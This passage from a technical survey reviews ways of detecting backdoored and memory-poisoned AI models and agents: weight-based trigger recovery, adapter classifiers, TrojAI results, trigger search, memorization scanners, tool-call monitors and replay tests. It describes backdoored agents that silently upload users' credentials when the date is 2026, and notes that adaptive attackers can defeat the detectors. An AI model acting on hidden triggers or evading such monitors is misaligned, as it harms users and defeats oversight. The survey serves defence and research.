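(1-d)^k ,
$$

which is about 51% for three entries and a weak filter that stops 20% of them. This may be why the filter for unusual entries hardly affected direct attacks but stopped more than half of the split ones. Incomplete retrieval also protected the agents. With checks before saving in place, the agent stored all the pieces but failed to retrieve them together in 38.59% of split cases. When it did retrieve them together, they changed its response 83.6% of the time.

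### Scores and lists

Another option is to give every entry a trust score and save only those above a threshold. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, against attacks meant to swap one patient's data for another's. The score combined a search for known suspicious phrases with checks on the agent's output, made partly by a language model. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

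Sunil and colleagues recommend setting the threshold more carefully, but no threshold could have separated the poisoned entries from the harmless ones in the Gemini test. The score measured the model's confidence, and all 82 saved entries, including the 28 harmless ones, had a perfect score of 1.0.

Dash and colleagues propose that developers specify what an agent may store, what actions it may take and which addresses it may contact, then check each memory entry against those rules. The rules would work something like the list of sensitive actions that software scanners use. Dash and colleagues did not test this. The check would probably catch a note telling the agent to send invoices to an unknown address. It would do little about the marketing prompts that Microsoft found, because recommending a company is a normal part of an assistant's job.

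## Can a trigger be read from a model's weights without running the model?

Researchers can read a trigger from a small model's weights, at least when the trigger is a simple phrase that nobody has tried to hide from the detector. Weights are numbers, and teaching a model a trigger changes them in ways that researchers have learned to recognize. Most tools known as model scanners look for ordinary program code packed into a model's file, and they can't detect behavior that the model has learned.

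### Scanning the file

Many models come as pickle files, a Python storage format that the PyTorch library uses by default. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, loading a pickle file can run whatever code someone has put in it. An attacker could therefore hide an ordinary logic bomb in a model, and it would run on the computer of anyone who loaded the file. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models, shows users which outside code each pickle file calls. Tools such as Picklescan and ModelScan check for dangerous calls, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

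These scanners miss some malicious files. The security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the site's scans had not flagged as unsafe. One of the company's engineers thought the models looked more like a test of a new technique than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), researchers uploaded their own harmful test files to the site. One of its three scanners detected none of them, and the other two detected only some. Code found inside a model file is also not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

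A better file scanner still would not find a backdoor in the weights. *DITTO* (2026) compares such scanners on 1,051 pickle models, 92 of them malicious. The malicious ones run commands, open network connections, tamper with files or steal data, all of which require code. A model can learn to agree with wrong answers when it sees a certain phrase without any such code in its file. Hugging Face offers safetensors, a format that stores the weights without code. Switching to it removes the risk from hidden programs but does not remove a learned backdoor.

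### How to find a trigger in the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, looks for traces of the learned behavior in a model's weights without running the model. Other methods that recover a trigger, including Microsoft's scanner, run the suspect model, which an auditor may not want to do. Khilar's method requires the suspect model's weights, its base model and at least six other fine-tuned versions of that base model that the auditor knows are clean. The clean versions can be trained for a different task.

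A model has to notice a phrase before it can react to it. The method therefore concentrates on the early layers, the first stages of computation that each token passes through. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the early weights should now respond to that token differently, and the change should be unusually large compared with other tokens. Khilar tests for this in four steps:

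1. Subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect's. The trusted model is one of the clean fine-tuned versions. The result for each matrix is $\Delta W$, the difference between the two.
2. Measure how strongly the difference acts on every token in the vocabulary. A token reaches each layer as a list of numbers, $x$. The auditor obtains these lists by running the base model, which is already trusted, and then multiplies them by $\Delta W$. A large result means that the two models treat the token differently.
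3. Compare each token's score with its usual score among clean models.
4. Rank the tokens by their highest adjusted score anywhere in the early layers, discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token at the top.

For token $k$ at location $\ell$ in the network, the score from step 2 is

$$
a_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \lVert \Delta W_M\, x_\ell(k) \rVert ,
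$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is the set of matrices that take in the token there. Step 3 turns this into

$$
z_\ell(k) = \frac{a_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)} ,
$$

where $\mu_\ell(k)$ and $s_\ell(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the same token's score when the auditor compares clean models with one another.

The method fails without step 3, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" scores 5.0 in a suspect model and "ledger" scores only 1.2. If "the" averages 4.8 among clean models with a standard deviation of 0.4, its adjusted score is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its adjusted score is 8, far above that of "the". Khilar tested the method on three triggers, and it found a trigger token in all three cases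 with the adjustment and in none without it.

One of the real triggers was "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into four tokens. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, with no information about the phrase, its length or whether there was a backdoor. An auditor with that word could confirm the backdoor within minutes by typing likely phrases into the model, which does require running it, but with a specific phrase to look for. Khilar had also trained the model to answer correctly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method could not succeed just by detecting that an opening phrase was special.

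### What the results support

Khilar fixed the scoring method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method correctly identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, both with fewer than 400 million weights. The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, each trained into two or three models, so they provide weaker evidence than 14 models with different triggers would. Khilar had also used the two GPT-2 phrases when deciding which layers to scan.

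An auditor can also use the same scores to check whether a model has a backdoor, flagging it if its top score is higher than any found in clean models. At first, this flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Khilar then rescaled every model's differences to a typical size. After this correction, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored one. The sample is small, but the correction is useful because auditors rarely know how someone else trained a model.

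A trigger can be identified from weights that the backdoor does not need in order to work. Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Disabling the backdoor this way required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The method also ranked the trigger first in a model that had lost its backdoor during further training. It therefore detects a correlate of the trigger that training leaves behind along with the backdoor. An auditor can use the method to choose which phrase to test, but has to run the test to find out whether the backdoor works.

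Someone who can't repair a model can still use a recovered token to defend against the attack. Khilar deleted the token from each prompt before it reached the model, which cut the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 5% across six triggers without reducing ordinary accuracy. One round of fine-tuning on clean data, tried on 17 models, left the rate at 99%.

Attackers who know the method can defeat it. Khilar built two kinds of attack to do this, and the method recovered the trigger from none of 16 models in one test and none of 8 in the other. In the second test, the backdoor still worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first at one or more individual locations in those eight models, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would produce. Cryptographers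 have proved that some backdoors an attacker builds directly into the weights cannot be found by any efficient inspection.

The method misses some triggers even when the attacker doesn't know about it. It reports only tokens made of letters, so it could not report a trigger such as the year 2024. It can also miss a trigger that is a whole topic, such as the sea, because the topic is spread over many words. The subtraction also cancels anything that both models share. If someone poisoned the base model during pretraining, its fine-tuned versions may all contain the backdoor, and comparing them with one another will not reveal it.

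Khilar tested the full method on one artificial task with one payload, using models of up to about 500 million weights. An earlier version, which did not compare the model with clean ones, ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The full method may do better at that size, but nobody has published a test.

### Detectors that only give a label

Most weight-based detectors classify a model as clean or poisoned without identifying a trigger. Many of them examine adapters, small files of weight changes that people share and add to a base model. The most common kind, LoRA, stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. Adapters suit these detectors because the file already contains the difference that Khilar has to calculate.

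Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, so its effect on the weights should be concentrated. Any change to a matrix can be broken down into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, known as singular values. One of their measures is the share that belongs to the strongest direction:

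$$
E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j} .
$$

The detector calculates five such measures for each of four matrices in one layer and feeds the 20 numbers to a simple classifier. It correctly classified all 100 test adapters in each of three model families, using models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

This test is larger than Khilar's, but the detector also had many more examples to learn from, with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for every family. The poisoned adapters used for training and testing had the same two triggers, so the perfect score doesn't show that the detector would recognize a new one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Each family's test included only 50 clean adapters, and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would still flag none of the 50 about 8% of the time.

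Their work can also reveal part of the payload. For the Llama adapters, they listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction pushed the model toward. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, a token from the payload ranked around fifth on average. At 1%, payload tokens were almost always missing from the list.

A detector that works on one model may fail on another. Lelle (2026, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) measured how unevenly the changes are spread across the parts of an adapter. On a 1.5-billion-weight base model, this measure separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its AUROC fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The random starting point of training affected the measure more than the poison did. Thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank, which is the size of its small matrices. A threshold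 set at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Adapters come with a file that lists their rank, so a defender can at least set a separate threshold for each rank.

Detection from weights can still work at seven billion weights. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a classifier that learns directly from adapter weights and was 98.3% to 100% accurate on adapters for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Lelle's result may therefore reflect the weakness of a single hand-picked number more than the size of the model. However, such a classifier has to learn from poisoned examples, and a defender may have none that resemble the next attack.

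Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to detect backdoors without poisoned examples or a reference model. They trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of roughly 4,400 tiny networks, many with harmless defects such as dead neurons. They then used its answers to score networks with backdoors, which it had never seen. The AUROC was 0.93 on one type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four. A hand-made statistic slightly outperformed the language model on the type of backdoor it suited (0.93 against 0.89), but on a fainter type it scored 0.45, below chance, while the language model scored 0.77.

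That consistency is valuable when nobody knows which attack to expect, but the language model raises far too many false alarms for routine use. At the setting that caught 94% of the first type of backdoor, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 1 network in 1,000 were backdoored, only about 1 alarm in 200 would be correct. The networks have only about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues say that feeding whole weight matrices to the language model becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

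### What the TrojAI program found

The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Starting in 2020, research teams built detectors, and separate teams tested them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models, including image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the payload, and it did better as models grew.

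One of the weight-analysis methods was a simple classifier that the researchers tested with and without subtracting a reference model first. These are its AUROC scores, with the best score from any other detector for comparison:

| Task | With reference | Without reference | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (round 10) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition (round 11) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
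| Object detection (round 13) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents (round 14) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (round 15) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Simulated agents (round 16) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Subtracting a reference improved results by up to 0.07 in some rounds and made little difference in the others. This classifier could work without a reference partly because it had a collection of 120 to 288 models for each task. Even so, in round 13 it did no better than guessing on a task where another detector reached 0.93.

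Comparing models' weights works only if their internal units are in the same order, which is true of fine-tuned versions of one base model but not of models trained from scratch. On two sets of image models trained from scratch, the classifier scored 0.54 and 0.44. Sorting the weights by value before comparing them raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting discards each weight's position, and it lowered the score on some models whose units were already in the same order, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80.

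Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis performs "best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets significantly worse on large, complex ones. When they kept the data and the type of trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. They suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes. The detector may also have needed more examples for larger models, because they gave it more numbers to learn from. The program largely left out models with more than 7 billion weights, and today's frontier models are far larger.

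Many detectors were also extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which caused Khilar's two false alarms. Weaker backdoors were sometimes harder to find. In one round on language models, the top four detectors of any type scored perfectly on the official test, but on a small set of models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, their scores varied widely and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

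Some false alarms pointed to real flaws. An image model trained mostly on photos of cows in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans and report that they often led detectors to flag clean models. An auditor looking for sabotage would count such a flag as an error, but it could help a developer check whether the model is safe to use.

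The main advantage of weight analysis is speed. In six of seven rounds, one system checked all the test models in under an hour. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a first screen and then confirming any suspicious model with trigger inversion, which is slower but can produce the trigger itself as evidence.

### How this compares with scanning code

Code scanners and weight scanners both look for a condition tied to an action, but code scanners can report much more about both. TriggerScope reports a readable condition, such as a date check, and the sensitive operation it controls. Khilar's method reports one word of the condition and nothing about the action, and a detector that only labels models reports neither. TriggerScope can also examine a program without comparing it to others, while Khilar's method needs a base model and several clean related models. An auditor can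 often get or make these for an open model, but probably not for one built on a company's private base.

Researchers have tested weight scanners mostly on backdoored and clean models they made themselves, under similar conditions. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to Lelle, trained by many people in many different ways. Code scanners have been tested on far more realistic collections, such as Samhi and Bartel's half a million apps, where false alarms were much more common than in the original test. Even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms on 200,000 adapters.

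## Can testing make an unknown trigger fire?

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can still try many inputs and hope that one of them meets the condition. Suppose that the payload occurs on a share $p$ of the test inputs. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs

$$
n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}
$$

tests. A trigger that fires on 1 input in 100 takes about 300 tests, and one that fires on 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

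A date is easier, because the tester can work through every possible value. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so 3,650 runs, each with the clock set to a different day, would set off any payload that depends only on the day. The tester has to control the clock that the system reads. If a program gets the time from a remote server, the tester has to fake that server's reply. Each run also has to last long enough for the payload to act. One of the NuGet packages that Pandya found waits 30 to 90 minutes before it interferes with an industrial machine, so a one-minute run on the right date would miss the interference.

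Trigger phrases are far harder to find by testing. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. That makes about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token phrases, which would take about 185,000 years to test at a million per second. Testing for triggers like this is practical only if something narrows the search.

### Solving for the trigger in a program

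An analyst often begins by running a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage. According to *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007), the program tends to do nothing unusual, because its trigger condition doesn't hold. The analyst then reads some of the code, guesses which setting to change and runs the program again, repeating this until the payload appears or time and patience run out.

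Their tool, MineSweeper, calculates the right setting instead. Their example is a worm that attacks a website at 10:06 on November 9. A randomly chosen minute of the year has a 1 in 525,600 chance of being the right one, so blind testing would take about 1.6 million runs. But the worm has to compare the clock with four numbers, and MineSweeper uses those comparisons to work out the date:

1. The analyst chooses the inputs that might contain the trigger, such as the clock, the keyboard or network messages. MineSweeper can suggest some by watching what the program reads.
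2. The tool runs the program but treats the chosen inputs as unknowns. It uses ordinary numbers for everything else.
3. At each branch that depends on an unknown, it writes down what would have to be true for the program to go each way. If $F$ is the condition for getting this far and $e$ is the new test, one side requires $F \wedge e$ and the other $F \wedge \neg e$.
4. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, checks whether each side is possible and supplies an example.
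5. The tool runs the program in isolation with those values, so that the analyst can watch the payload.

After four branches, the formula for the worm is

$$
(\text{day} = 9) \wedge (\text{hour} = 10) \wedge (\text{month} = 11) \wedge (\text{minute} = 6),
$$

which needs hardly any solving. This is symbolic execution again, the technique that TriggerScope uses to make conditions readable, but MineSweeper uses it to produce inputs that meet them.

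Brumley and colleagues tried the tool on four real programs:

| Program | What sets it off | Branches that depend on the trigger | Time to explore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | Date | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky, an email worm | Date and hour | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger | Title of the open window | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Tribe Flood Network, an attack tool | Network message | 14 | 21 minutes |

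The tool found that NetSky attacks on February 26, 2004, between 6 and 9 in the morning, which matched a security company's published account. Both worms were packed, meaning compressed so that their code is hidden until they run. Packing hampers static scanners but not MineSweeper, which reads each instruction as the program executes it.

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on only four programs, all already known to be malicious, so their results don't establish a detection rate. They also ran no harmless programs to measure the false positive rate. Another problem is that the number of paths can grow very quickly. Fourteen yes-or-no branches allow up to $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations, although MineSweeper saves time by trying new branches before repeating a loop. The keylogger searches the window title one letter at a time, which slowed MineSweeper so much that the researchers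 had to give it a hand-written summary of that step.

The solver fails on some conditions, such as a test of a cryptographic hash (a scrambled version of the input that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse). Brumley and colleagues suggest running the code behind such a branch anyway, which could reveal the payload without revealing the trigger. Many years later, *Malware MultiVerse* (2021) reviewed several symbolic execution tools for malware, including theirs, and judged that none fully automated the work.

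### Why a model has no list of branches

A model runs the same sequence of calculations whether or not its input contains a trigger. The software that runs the model has branches, but they are the same for a clean model as for a backdoored one, because the backdoor is in the weights. Some parts of the network are more active on some inputs than on others, but there are a great many of them, they also help produce ordinary answers, and none has to correspond to the trigger. A solver therefore has no short list of conditions to work through.

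A tester with the weights can use gradients instead. Because the model's calculations are smooth, the tester can compute which changes to an input would make a chosen output more likely, make those changes and repeat. The tester has to know which output to aim for.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested how far this approach could go. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 payloads, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). Competitors received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The contest used two models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

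The organizers gave one score for making the payload appear and another, called recall, for resemblance to the planted triggers. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a payload and $X$ is a team's set of guesses,

$$
\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y),
$$

where BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. Recall here is a similarity score and not the share of triggers that a team found.

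On the smaller model, the winning entry scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because some words match by luck. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won that track, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no team identified the intended triggers.

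The search went wrong because many other strings also produced the payloads. When Straznickas and colleagues started their search from the real triggers, it moved away from about two thirds of them toward strings that made the payload even more likely. Maloyan and colleagues think that models may have such accidental triggers even when nobody has planted a backdoor. If so, an auditor who forces a model to produce a harmful command has not shown that the model has a backdoor.

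Real defenders would probably also lack the list of payloads, the sample triggers and the original model that the contestants had, as Straznickas and colleagues point out. On the other hand, the organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches, and the contestants were not given the easier task of detecting whether someone had tampered with a model at all.

### Getting a model to repeat its training text

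In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that doesn't need to know the payload. It relies on memorization. Language models remember some of their training text, and the backdoored ones in their experiments remembered poisoned examples better than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files, but no base model or clean relatives for comparison, which Khilar's method requires. It has four steps:

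1. **Draw out training text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model then makes up a message, which is often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and collects strings that appear in at least a third of a group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA. The largest group supplies the candidates.
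3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of some ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. **Confirm by behavior.** It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to suggest a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is the average, over the prompts, of

$$
\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}},
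$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts. Attention is the mechanism that controls how much each token influences the processing of later ones, and the first part measures how much attention the prompt pays to the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger limits the model to a few possible responses. The third part measures how probable the model's usual answer remains with the candidate in front. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, so the lowest total is the most suspicious.

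Most of the test models had a backdoor like the fixed-sentence one in *Sleeper Agents*. For these, step 4 runs the model on 24 simple questions with different answers and flags it if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. The other models had a version of that paper's insecure-code backdoor, so the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

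It found 36 of 41 fixed-output models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models, and flagged none of 13 clean models. A scanner with a true false positive rate of $f$ would pass 13 clean models with probability $(1-f)^{13}$. This is 5% when

$$
f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21,
$$

so the clean result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold when a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. False alarms should at least be quick to dismiss, since each comes with a phrase to test.

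The 47 backdoored models contain only two different triggers, one for each payload, so the results provide little evidence of how well the scanner would work on a third. About half of the examples in each training set were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorize the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors from fine-tuning. A backdoor from 250 documents in a huge pretraining collection might be much harder to extract.

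Using the scanner also requires some idea of the payload, though not its exact wording, because the researchers used different score weights and a different final check for each kind of backdoor. A check for similar answers would probably not detect an agent that deletes a file while giving its usual reply. The researchers say other checks could cover other payloads.

Of the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, three had a payload so prominent that step 3 chose a piece of it instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never among the candidates. Two competing detectors did worse on the models where the researchers compared them with the Microsoft scanner, which caught 67% to 100% of each family. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct a fixed payload, caught 43% to 92% of each family of models it could finish scanning within a day. ICLScan caught 0% to 67%, even with the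 exact payload in its instructions.

### When part of a trigger is enough

The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger. In two of the Llama models, its best string shared little more than a punctuation mark with the planted trigger, but that string still set off the payload every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of the trigger was needed by giving models random selections of its tokens. The Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. Models from the Phi-4-mini family needed a closer match, and there was no clear pattern by size.

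A model that responds to part of its trigger phrase is much easier to test blindly. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ five-token phrases. But if a single token from the phrase is enough, a tester can try the whole vocabulary in 32,000 runs, which is feasible on one computer for a small model. Testers can't assume that a partial phrase will work, though, because Hubinger and colleagues found that further training could make a model respond to fewer variations of its trigger.

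Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and did not settle how well the scanner detects triggers that vary with context. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defenses.

It also can't scan a model that users reach only over the internet, because it needs the model's files. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a simpler method that only requires sending messages to the model. Each reply is fed back to the model as the next user message. In 120 of these chains across six backdoored models, five of the six models eventually wrote one of their own triggers, which then set off the payload on the next step. But no model produced more than 4 of its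 11 types of trigger. Triggers also made up 80% of the user messages in the training data, and a model with a rarer trigger would be less likely to write it.

### Catching date-conditioned tool calls

A backdoored agent can do harm without writing anything suspicious in its reply. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out software tasks through commands called tool calls. When the system date was in 2026, the agents added a call that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of requests without it. With the model's randomness turned off, none of the replies mentioned the upload. An ordinary model that saw the same upload in its history mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

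A tester who suspected a date trigger could have found this backdoor in minutes by putting a different year in the system prompt of each request. Ten requests would cover a decade, but the tester would need to check the tool calls rather than the replies. Pallakonda and colleagues note that the trigger could just as well be a region, an account or a topic, so they looked for methods that don't require guessing it.

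One of these raises the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. At high temperatures, the agents sometimes made the hidden call even though the date was wrong. The table gives the range across six backdoored models, with the number of tests that the $3/p$ rule implies:

| Temperature | Untriggered prompts that set off the payload | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
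|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.6% | 500 or more |
| 1.5 | 0.98% to 2.54% | About 120 to 310 |
| 2.0 | 2.06% to 4.12% | About 75 to 150 |

Clean models trained on the same conversations never made the call in 12,000 attempts. However, the researchers recognized the call by searching for its exact text, which a real tester wouldn't know. They suggest using a general detector of dangerous calls instead, but have not tested that on other payloads. Their best open detector wrongly flags 1.73% of harmless calls. At that rate, false alarms would be nearly as common as the leaks from some of the backdoored models, so the tester would need many more prompts and a good estimate of the normal false-alarm rate.

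That detector was designed to monitor agents in use. It inspects every tool call before it runs, so it does not have to find the trigger in advance. A small classifier labels each call, and a language model then reads the conversation behind any call that the classifier considers critical and judges whether the user's request justifies it. On 10,007 calls, these were the results:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False positive rate | Average delay per call |
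|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

All the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the 100% detection rate applies to one kind of upload in many different conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues say that the monitor's performance on varied payloads is a separate question. The classifier had not seen this payload in training, however. The false positive rates rest on better evidence, because the harmless calls included thousands of different commands. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would still have about 17 of them wrongly blocked.

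Comparing weights also worked, but only with a clean model trained by the same recipe. The backdoored models' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original model's as the clean models' weights had. A company that hosts models might be able to train a clean model for comparison, but few users could. Standard safety and factuality benchmarks did not separate the backdoored models from the clean ones, because they average over ordinary questions, where a good backdoor doesn't change the model's behavior.

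### What a high accuracy figure can hide

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns each reply into an embedding and measures its distance from the average embedding of the model's safe replies. The system also inserts simple questions with known answers and checks whether the replies to them have changed. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, and calls the system the first practical solution to backdoor detection.

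The whole test consists of 40 replies from one model to the same five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. The researchers knew the trigger and typed it in themselves, so they did not test whether the system could find one. All 20 triggered replies contain the same hostile phrase. A plain text search for that phrase would have scored 100%, while their system missed three of the 20.

They also chose the alarm thresholds to maximize a combined score for precision and recall, and don't mention testing them on a separate set of replies. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on 20 safe replies. The counts are also inconsistent, since the paper lists 20 detections and 3 misses among 20 triggered replies. Seventeen detections and 3 misses would match the reported accuracy, so this may be a simple mix-up.

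Accuracy is a poor measure for rare triggers. If 1 reply in 100,000 is triggered, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and covers only one backdoor, and they recommend testing on at least 1,000 replies.

### Replaying tasks against a copy of memory

An agent's memory gives a tester a good idea of future inputs, which a public model doesn't. Someone who asks an assistant for expense summaries and travel bookings this month will probably ask for them again next month. The tester can copy the memory store, connect the copy to simulated email and banking tools, and run typical requests to see what the agent would do. The tester can also move the date forward. The copy should be restored before every run so that memories from earlier tests don't carry over.

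Testers should vary the requests. In *MemoryDojo*'s runs with Graphiti, about 8% of later tasks were affected, which suggests 38 tests by the $3/p$ rule. But three quarters of those runs had no affected task, so more requests of the same kind could still fail to trigger an entry in such a store.

A tester can check whether memory caused an action by repeating the request without the agent's memories. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) uses this comparison as an optional check, and attributes unsafe behavior to memory only if the agent behaves safely without its memories. Finding the responsible entry takes more runs. With 100 requests and 500 entries, comparing the full store with an empty one takes 200 runs, while deleting each entry in turn takes 50,000, not counting repeats to allow for the model's randomness.

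Deletion should work well against an attack split across several harmless-looking notes, which is hard for filters to catch, because removing any necessary note would stop the payload. It should work poorly when the agent has copied a planted entry.

Researchers have built most of the parts of such a test, but for other purposes. *MemAudit* (2026) investigates harm that someone has already observed, deleting one memory at a time and repeating the task to see which memory caused it. *MemForm* (2026) runs identical tasks on clean and poisoned histories to measure how much damage the poison does, but a defender would have no clean history for comparison.

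*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) comes closer to a detector. It probes a set of memories with three or four specially designed questions and scores how well the answers reveal a false lesson, such as a belief that film reviews with a certain symbol are always positive. Those lessons are misleading patterns in the agent's experience, not planted triggers. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's next step without letting it take effect, once with the user's real request and once with a neutral substitute, to detect instructions hidden in outside content. It checks the current task and does not search a memory store for entries that might matter later.

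None of these studies measures how often replay would find an unknown planted entry before it did harm, or how often it would raise a false alarm. False alarms could be the bigger problem, because memory is supposed to change what an agent does, so a difference between the two runs does not by itself indicate poisoning.

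## What can interpretability show that testing cannot?

A behavioral test reveals a backdoor only if the payload appears. Activations can reveal more because they change before the model writes anything, and sometimes they change even on prompts that don't trigger the payload.

Defenders could use interpretability for monitoring or auditing. Monitoring means detecting a backdoor as it fires. The attacker supplies the trigger, so the defender only has to recognize its effect. Auditing means finding a dormant backdoor before anyone triggers it, when the defender has no triggered prompt to examine. The highest published accuracy figures are for monitoring and don't apply to auditing.

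### Linear probes

For each token, a model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that list. A linear probe reduces the list $h$ to a single score by multiplying it by a fixed list $d$, known as a direction:

$$
s = d \cdot h = \sum_i d_i h_i .
$$

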